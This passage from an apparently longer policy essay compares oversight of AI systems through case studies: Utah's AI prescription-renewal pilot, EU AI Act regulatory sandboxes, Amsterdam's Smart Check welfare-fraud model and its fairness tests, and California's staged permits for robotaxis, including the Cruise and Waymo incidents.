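According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Even with the 91 per cent agreement rate, the six or seven doubtful renewals in every 100 requests would go straight to a pharmacy in phase three. Many might do no harm, but a doctor would see only a few of them, after they had gone to the pharmacy.

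Like the approval rate in Claude Code, the agreement rate doesn't measure how carefully the reviewers looked. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI system had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

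### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient who isn't reassessed may spend months or years on a treatment that is outdated or works poorly.

The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, when the state announced it. Officials had signed it more than ten weeks earlier, so they had time to consult the state medical board. Doctronic promised in its plan to share results with the board.

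The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Boyd had explained the safeguards to the board in March. The officials considered the trial safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the board to review the data with them, but reminded it that its role was advisory.

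That answer applies to phase one, but the board's objection is much stronger against the later phases, in which the system would issue renewals before a doctor had seen them. The trial is meant to find out whether it can do so safely. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned in May that human review in those phases would become episodic instead of continuous.

The criticism still changed the trial. Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and the May memorandum proposed new restrictions in response:

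- Remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, along with similar drugs.
- Ask patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots about bleeding and planned surgery before every refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor.
- Require regular doctor's visits for long-term use of the steroid prednisone, and never renew short courses of steroids automatically.
- Require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure.

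The state's slides later confirmed that one drug had been removed from the list. Clinicians working with the state had screened the list before launch and removed several risky drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The new proposals may also have gaps. They name apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel as the clot-preventing drugs that need extra questions, but omit ticagrelor, which the contract puts in the same class.

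### The argument over health records

Critics also wanted Doctronic to consult a patient's full health record. A dispensing record would list the blood-pressure pills a patient collected in March, but not an April blood test that showed failing kidneys.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring patients to share their records or have a free video appointment before any renewal. It rejected this because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people the trial could help most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and ask those who decline why.

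The office mainly argued that ordinary care often falls short of the critics' standard. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of refill requests with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's permission, based on the pharmacy's records.

This comparison is fair in principle, because patients who can't use Doctronic don't automatically get a thorough check-up instead. But the memorandum also concedes that past test results matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see and talk to the patient. It then argues that full records would add little because the list already leaves out the drugs that depend most on recent tests. Yet it also proposes up-to-date laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and chlorthalidone, which were all on the list.

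### How an EU sandbox works

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU moved the deadline to August 2027, in the same law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

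The European Commission adopted common rules for these sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the regulation's introductory part, which confirms the deadline of 2 August 2027 and explains the aims. The Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sets out the procedure article by article. The Commission revised the text before adopting it, so details from the draft may have changed.

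Suppose a small company has built software that ranks job applicants, and it isn't sure how to show that the rankings are fair. It would go through the following steps.

**Admission.** The company applies to the national authority. Under the draft, the company qualifies if its system is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek report on the final regulation, gives the same condition. The authority then considers whether the project raises a real legal difficulty, what regulators could learn from it, how innovative and mature it is, and whether the public would benefit. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, while the authority can charge larger firms its actual costs. The draft gives the authority three months to decide. A rejected company has the right to see its file, get reasons and appeal.

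The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the goals, the legal requirements they will examine, the safeguards and an end date. If the company wants to try the software on real applicants, the plan must describe that test. The draft rules require a procedure for serious incidents only where the authority considers one necessary and appropriate.

**Supervision.** The authority advises the company, keeps records and can demand more information. A data protection authority also takes part when the project uses personal data. Under certain conditions, Article 59 of the Act lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

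Under the draft, the authority can suspend the tests or the whole project if the company breaks the plan, or if testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can adequately reduce. The company can also ask to stop. The authority must then inform the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act.

When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority gives it written proof of the work it completed and an exit report on the lessons, which the draft requires within two months. Neither document counts as approval of the product, and the company must still show that its software meets the Act's requirements. But the bodies that check this should count the documents in the company's favour to speed up the assessment.

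A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage its experiment causes to other people. If the ranking software unfairly rejected a qualified applicant during a test, the authority might be unable to fine the company, but the applicant could still seek compensation under the applicable liability law.

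Article 60 also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and Article 61 covers participants' informed consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* reports that amendments extending such testing took effect on 2 August 2026.

### National pilots and the EU-level sandbox

Spain began early with a pilot sandbox. Its AI authority, AESIA, drew on the pilot to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Companies that never took part can also use the guidelines, which is one of the better arguments for a sandbox. A regulator can work out the answer to a difficult question with one company and publish it for others facing the same question.

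Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) describes a similar purpose in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Officials help businesses with new and complicated legal questions so that their systems comply with the law before launch, and the exit report should help those systems reach the market faster.

The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It would cover the AI systems that the Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The final regulation's introduction uses the word "may", so this sandbox is optional, unlike the national ones. According to the law firm CMS, it would have started in 2028 under the original proposal. Small companies and somewhat larger growing ones would get priority. The Office would have to work closely with national authorities, which should help companies that want to sell one product in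 several countries.

### Live use and preparation for the market

The word "sandbox" covers two quite different arrangements here.

| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | A sandbox under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To find out whether a service is safe enough to justify relaxed rules | To help a company comply with existing rules before it sells a system |
| Legal relief | The state stops enforcing licensing rules and some telehealth rules | The Act's requirements remain, but a participant acting in good faith avoids fines |
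| People affected | Patients who get real prescriptions | Members of the public only if the plan includes real-world tests |
| Power to stop | At any time and for any reason | On specified grounds, such as a serious risk that nobody can reduce (draft rules) |
| At the end | Normal rules return, and the company submits a final report | The company gets an exit report, but no approval |

In Utah, officials supervise a service that patients already depend on. An EU sandbox is closer to legal advice combined with testing, and it normally ends before the product reaches most users, so an unexpected fault in the job-ranking software would probably appear after thousands of employers had bought it.

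Each design suits a different problem. Legal advice would not have helped Doctronic much, because the law plainly reserved the task for licensed people. Our job-ranking company faces no such barrier and needs to know what the law requires of it, so a sandbox that suspended the fairness rules would give it the wrong kind of help.

European policy leaves room for the Utah model in other fields. On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, it allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the recommendation, countries should set clear rules on who can take part, who is liable and how to stop an experiment that could cause harm. It also encourages cross-border trials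 and joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes.

The recommendation is not binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argued that the Commission's September proposal for it went beyond modest coordination because it could simplify regulation from the bottom up. Simplifying regulation this way would require trials whose results lawmakers can trust.

### Do sandboxes work?

So far, the evidence on AI sandboxes consists mostly of outputs, such as Spain's guidelines and Utah's monthly reports. These show that regulators have been active and have learned something, but not that patients are healthier or products are safer.

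Utah's case for its trial begins with the harm that results when people don't take their medicines. The May memorandum cites estimates that link this to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and to avoidable costs of $100 billion to $300 billion. Nobody yet knows how much of this harm quicker renewals can prevent. Some patients stop because of side effects or because they feel well, and some of Doctronic's customers would have renewed anyway.

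Patients who choose an AI service may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients. If so, even excellent results would be weak evidence of how well the service works for a frail 80-year-old with six prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists unknown self-selection among the reasons why nobody can yet judge the service with confidence. A stronger test would offer the service to a random half of a group of similar patients, then compare how many in each half had their medicines and how many went to hospital over the following year.

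Evaluators can also judge a sandbox by whether its companies attract investment or stay in business, but this has a selection problem too. Suppose 70 of 100 companies in a sandbox survive for three years, compared with 50 of 100 rejected applicants. Selection could explain the difference, because the EU's draft rules tell authorities to consider a proposal's "maturity and economic viability", so they would choose companies that were likely to survive anyway. Investors may also treat admission as a mark of quality, which would raise a company's funding without improving its product.

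Authorities could reduce this bias fairly easily by drawing lots among applicants they consider equally good. The final regulation lets them take their own capacity into account, so popular sandboxes will probably have to turn away suitable applicants anyway. With a lottery, later differences between the companies that won and lost the draw would be much more informative. A company that lost might think this unfair, though it is perhaps no more unfair than being rejected on a very fine judgement about its maturity. The regulation provides for evaluations by the Commission and the member states' AI board, and allows an independent body to carry them out.

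### Regulators who grow close to the company

A regulator that works with a company for months may begin to see things as the company does. The extreme form is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. Officials who have publicly backed a sandbox trial also have a reason to want it to succeed, which adds to the risk.

Utah offers some evidence for this worry. Its officials told the medical board that the state doesn't promote any private company, and the contract disclaims any endorsement. Yet the state had launched the trial with a press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), which called it an "emerging model that could reshape access to care". The contract forbids Doctronic from advertising the agreement without permission, but the company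 had little need to advertise it after the state's announcement.

The state's later conduct is evidence against regulatory capture. It published the contract and its critics' letters, disclosed that outside testers had found weaknesses, and challenged the company's liability terms. It also kept the trial in phase one rather than rushing it. A captured agency would probably have been less open, but this does not prove that officials would stop a popular service if the evidence turned against it.

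The EU limits officials' discretion in a different way, by requiring common selection criteria, reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. Those rules mainly protect applicants from unfair treatment. The public has weaker protection, because *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu) lets an authority publish an exit report only if the company explicitly agrees. Companies will be more willing to publish successes than failures. The draft rules partly correct this by letting authorities publish non-confidential key findings. They also require annual reports.

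### Protection for people in the trial

Doctronic's patients knew they were dealing with AI, had to consent and could ask for a doctor. The contract also prohibited the company from selling their data or using it for advertising. These protections are worth having, but consenting to an AI renewal doesn't help a patient recognise a bad one. For example, someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel fine and welcome a five-minute renewal.

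Defenders can reply that ordinary renewals carry the same danger, and that overworked doctors approve them without asking patients to sign a consent form. The memorandum's argument about refill queues partly supports this reply. But according to the memorandum, precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, so neither side can say how the AI system compares with normal care.

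A trial could collect some of this missing evidence. The state might ask Doctronic's patients for permission to contact a random sample of them after 90 days, find out whether they had been in hospital or changed medicines, and do the same for patients who renewed through a clinic. This would cost more than counting how often doctors agree with the software, but it would reveal some of the injuries that patients never report to Doctronic's complaints line.

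## Societal review: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates could criticise the project but, like Utah's medical board with the prescription trial, had no power to stop it. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. The city carried on, ran the model on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023, and stopped that November because it could not show that the model didn't discriminate.

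The project is unusually well documented. The city gave several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests. The city's account, on its research site Openresearch.amsterdam, differs from the journalists' on how well the model worked.

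### How Smart Check selected applications

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and refers suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes without warning. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations.

When officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, they wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. One city document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

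The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score.

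*Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone in a different department decided on the benefit. The model therefore never refused anyone. But an investigation is a burden even for applicants who eventually receive the benefit. Only the first employee could prevent that harm, by overruling the model, because the decision on the benefit came after the investigation.

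The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled these cases partly by subjective judgement, as the city admitted, so the model could learn their prejudices. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Past investigations also can't be used to measure how many errors there were among people nobody had suspected.

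### What counts as fair

The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted this share to be equal across groups, so that each would face needless investigations at the same rate.

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Serious errors appear in 100 of group A's applications and 200 of group B's. The model catches 80 per cent of the errors in both groups, but wrongly flags 40 applications from group A and 80 from group B. An engineer then makes the model flag fewer applications from group B, until it wrongly flags only 40 there too. The model now also misses more of group B's real errors.

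| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Share of serious errors missed | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The change makes the model fair by Amsterdam's measure. But flags, which used to be equally reliable in both groups, are now wrong more often in group A. People in group A could reasonably object that the city investigates them on weaker evidence and misses twice as large a share of the errors in group B.

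Honest applicants in group B could still complain, because the model wrongly flags 40 of the 800, or 5 per cent, compared with 40 of 900, or 4.4 per cent, in group A. For any group, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged equals the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of applications that are in order. If two groups have different shares of applications in order, they therefore cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same share of applicants wrongly flagged, unless the model wrongly flags nobody.

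Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another when the true error rates differ. That is too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. But the journalists' figures for Smart Check's original version show how much the choice of measure matters. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, which makes the non-Dutch rate about 30 per cent higher. Among people whose applications were in order, it flagged 43.9 per cent of the non-Dutch and 25.9 per cent of the Dutch, a rate about 70 per cent higher for the non-Dutch. Yet a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants (39.6 per cent) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3 per cent).

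If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the model would still have flagged about 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Honest non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch ones, even with the two groups equal by the city's measure. The true gap is uncertain because it depends on investigators' judgements of who had done something wrong.

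### Reweighting and the live pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Nationality was not among its inputs, but other features can correlate with it.

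The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. They gave more weight to non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and less to those who had made serious errors, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. The developers did not try to correct any other disparity.

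In spring 2023 (sources disagree about the exact months), the city began using the model on live applications, with real investigations to follow. The table shows which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
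| Women and men | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city had looked for bias by nationality, sex and age, but not by whether applicants had children. The journalists found a disparity between applicants with and without children, which the reweighting had increased. A correction meant to help migrants therefore seems to have made the model less fair to parents.

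Nobody has fully explained why the other disparities reversed in the pilot. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, and chance may also have contributed. For example, if the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the rate for women would have been about 22 per cent higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

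The journalists report that the model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants because more than half the cases in the training data were suspect. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but a low threshold would not explain the new bias.

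Openresearch.amsterdam describes the same pilot more favourably, reporting that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may rely on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports states that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel. If the model did replace their screening, any comparison with caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period.

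The accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, told the journalists that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. This falls short of proof of discrimination, but the city had made fair treatment a condition for continuing.

By then the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city cautioned that this was only an estimate, because existing staff had done much of the work.

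### Who could advise and who could decide

Many people reviewed Smart Check, but only the city's politicians could end it.

| Reviewer | Contribution | Power over the project |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council (welfare recipients and advocates) | Opposed the project and criticised particular variables | Advice only |
| Data protection officer, Personal Data Commission, Deloitte | Approved the project | Consulted by the city |
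| Hans de Zwart, digital-rights researcher | Criticised the reweighting, then recommended stopping | Advice only |
| Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink | Stopped the pilot | Could end it |
| City council | Examined the evaluation and agreed to the stop | Could vote on whether to continue |
| Journalists | Retested the model and found the disparity for parents | Publicity only |

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members. They met with the council twice more but did not persuade it. In a March 2022 letter, the council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered using everyone's data disproportionate. It also objected to specific variables, such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control.

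The city acted on the council's narrower objections by removing age and reducing the number of variables, which improved the model. It still went ahead with the project, although the council did not want the model built.

De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members felt "too much emotion" about the benefit system. That may be true, but the council's argument about proportionality didn't depend on emotion. The city could reasonably answer that caseworkers already screened every application and that the model might spare some people an investigation. Councillors could have weighed the two arguments if anyone had put the matter to a vote.

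The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte were more favourable, and all approved the project. The city also consulted the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, whose director, Sennay Ghebreab, warns that models built on historical data reproduce historical bias.

De Zwart, a former director of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, advised the city informally. In early 2023 he warned that reweighting might help migrants as a whole but leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. He argued that such biases would be hard to detect. Early in November he recommended that the city give up the model. He thought the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

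City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that the city was informing the council about the system rather than asking it to decide. In late November Groot Wassink told the council he had stopped the pilot. Two parties then asked for a technical session on the evaluation, and the following April the council agreed not to resume the project.

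Amsterdam stopped Smart Check without rejecting algorithms in general. In October 2023, the municipal government had written to the city's audit office that giving up algorithms completely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

The journalists requested the city's records in January 2023, before the pilot, but published their investigation more than 18 months after the pilot ended, so their findings cannot have caused the decision. Their work did let the public check the city's claims. Because European data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, the city ran the journalists' code itself and returned totals for eight groupings of applicants. This gave the journalists far more evidence than the register did. Lighthouse Reports admits that the method required trust and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but still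 recommends it as a template for auditing public algorithms.

### Two readings of the outcome

Defenders of the city can argue that review worked. Officials tested the model on old applications before it could affect anyone. They compared it with human caseworkers, removed variables that critics considered discriminatory, and set conditions the live pilot had to meet. When the model fell short, the alderman stopped it within months, despite years of work and a project manager who wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. A government less interested in review could have announced the favourable performance figures and kept the model.

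Critics can reply that the people most affected had rightly opposed the project 20 months earlier. The Participation Council had objected to the project's purpose, an objection no bias test could answer. The city treated the council's letter as a list of faults to fix, then used the model on real applicants. The project ended because the results were disappointing. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot.

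If the pilot had succeeded, the city would almost certainly have kept using Smart Check, with the Participation Council's objection still unanswered. The model's register entry mentioned continued monitoring after a successful pilot, and de Koning said of the reweighted version that "because it was fair" the team could continue. The critics are therefore right about the purpose, though the city deserves credit for its tests. A vote by the elected council in 2022, after reading the Participation Council's letter, might have gone either way, but it would have decided whether to build the model before the city spent another year on it.

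Stopping the model also did not make the old process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had itself measured. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and added that her group had always said so. Nobody had required the caseworkers to prove that they did not discriminate, and they would probably have found this as hard to prove as Smart Check's developers did.

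In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, Groot Wassink described a plan for enforcement staff to check some people at random, alongside checks prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a part in the staff's work. The city also promised a report on caseworkers' bias but, according to the Pulitzer Center article, postponed it several times.

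### When review comes late or through a court

Amsterdam's officials had in mind the national childcare-benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to select people for fraud investigations. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused almost 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt and some into poverty. The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

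Amnesty International (2023) concludes that a discriminatory algorithm contributed to the scandal. The harm also depended on officials demanding the money. Review came so late that it could only expose the harm and lead to compensation, after some families had lived with the consequences for years.

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined personal data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil-society groups sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but found the law too opaque and its safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion.

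The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI was biased, which would have been very difficult because the state kept the risk model secret. Their objection was similar to the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality and democratic control, but the court's ruling was binding. The ruling came more than five years after the law took effect, though, and few welfare applicants have the money and persistence for a lawsuit. Individual rights under EU law to complain and to receive an explanation may make some challenges easier, but people can only use them after learning that a system has affected their case.

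### Do registers and participation bodies change decisions?

A public algorithm register is supposed to make that discovery easier. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, a year after the Participation Council asked the city to stop. The entry lists the types of data the model used, the human checks and a contact address, which could help someone question an investigation. But neither the city nor the journalists credit the register with any part in the decision to stop, and the journalists had requested the records before the entry existed.

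The entry is also partly out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, and it correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the claims that Smart Check judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally than the old process, and it omits the pilot's results and the reason for stopping. Another city consulting the Algorithm Register could easily conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a successful model. A register would be more useful if entries had to include test results from live use and, for withdrawn systems, the reason for withdrawal.

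The evidence on participation is a little more encouraging, because the Participation Council did change the model's variables. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, argue that involving affected people makes decisions fairer and gives developers information they lack. Amsterdam's experience supports the second claim but is a warning about the first, because the city could use the council's information and still ignore its verdict.

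The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found it wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute caused it. The city set up a successor a year later under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city's executive appoints the new council's six to twelve members and must expressly weigh any advice it receives on time, but does not have to follow it. The rules also provide for more staff support and early information, but they bar members of the old council, so the people who argued over Smart Check cannot bring that experience to the new one.

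Rotterdam instead takes advice from academic experts, who make up its Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council on algorithms that began work in 2022. They are better able than most welfare recipients to spot a badly chosen threshold but, unlike them, don't risk a home visit if the model is wrong.

Better procedures may not persuade welfare recipients to accept AI decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which the prospect of a right to appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions, and most of their opposition remained. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in development. Amsterdam did that, and the group told the city to stop. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

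## All five together: robotaxis in California

California's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Private companies own them, and several public bodies share the power to restrict them, whereas Amsterdam both ran its fraud model and decided whether to stop it. The largest operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators.

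All five components apply to California's robotaxis. Companies report crashes and breakdowns, software confines each car to approved roads, and remote staff help when a car is stuck or its software can't determine how to proceed. The state issues permits in stages, starting with a supervised trial, as in a regulatory sandbox, though the cars must still obey traffic law. City officials, school districts and consumer groups can object, and some of their objections have become law.

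| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Grant, restrict, suspend or revoke permits to test and deploy self-driving cars | Its orders stop at the state line |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Decide whether a company may run a passenger service | Needs the DMV's permit to exist first |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Collect crash reports, investigate defects and oversee recalls across the country | Usually acts after a problem has appeared |
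| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigate incidents and recommend changes | Cannot enforce its recommendations |
| Police and emergency officials | Issue notices of traffic violations and order cars out of an area | The notices carry no set penalty |
| Cities and school districts | Record problems, object, ask a company to stop, or go to court | Cannot withdraw a permit |

The two state approvals are separate. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's latest rules leave the commission's requirements for robotaxis unchanged. When the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported.

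### Permits in stages

The California DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 test miles in each phase, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

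Fifty thousand miles is a short test for a large fleet. NHTSA (2025) estimated that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or 50,000 miles roughly every four hours. A test of that length should expose common faults, but a fault that appears once in a million miles would probably show up only after deployment.

Each permit specifies an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. This works as a guardrail, and it is easier to write than most rules for AI agents because a car's position can be measured.

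A company needs an amended permit, and normally another 25,000 test miles, before it can add a new area or type of road, change its operating hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The California DMV's list of changes that require an amendment does not include new software releases. The company only has to certify that it will make updates as needed to improve safety and keep up with the law. Yet a release can change overnight how every car in the fleet drives, much as the April 2025 update changed ChatGPT for all its users.

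### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. Under its rules at the time, the DMV could penalize Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

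On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the collision promptly but, according to the California State Assembly, was accused of misrepresenting the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the car dragging the pedestrian. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

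Cruise never regained its permit to drive without a human. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the service, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that it would not return.

The suspension worked as intended, since it took the cars off the road within about three weeks. But the DMV had to get the evidence from the company it was investigating. Current rules require companies to record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. In this crash, the car made its worst decision after the first impact, so a regulator who received only the required 30 seconds could still have missed it. The penalty for lying is probably the stronger protection, because a company that misrepresents safety information can lose its permit immediately, and competitors saw what happened to Cruise.

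The crash also shows that a fallback can cause harm. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and the DMV asks companies to explain how a failing car will get clear of traffic "to the extent practicable". But with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. Companies therefore have to test the fallback as carefully as they test normal driving.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

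American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of such a bus and past its whole left side while students were getting off.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, as it told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's required reports had not revealed the problem, because a standing federal order obliges companies to report crashes and there had been none. The agency already suspected there were more cases, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

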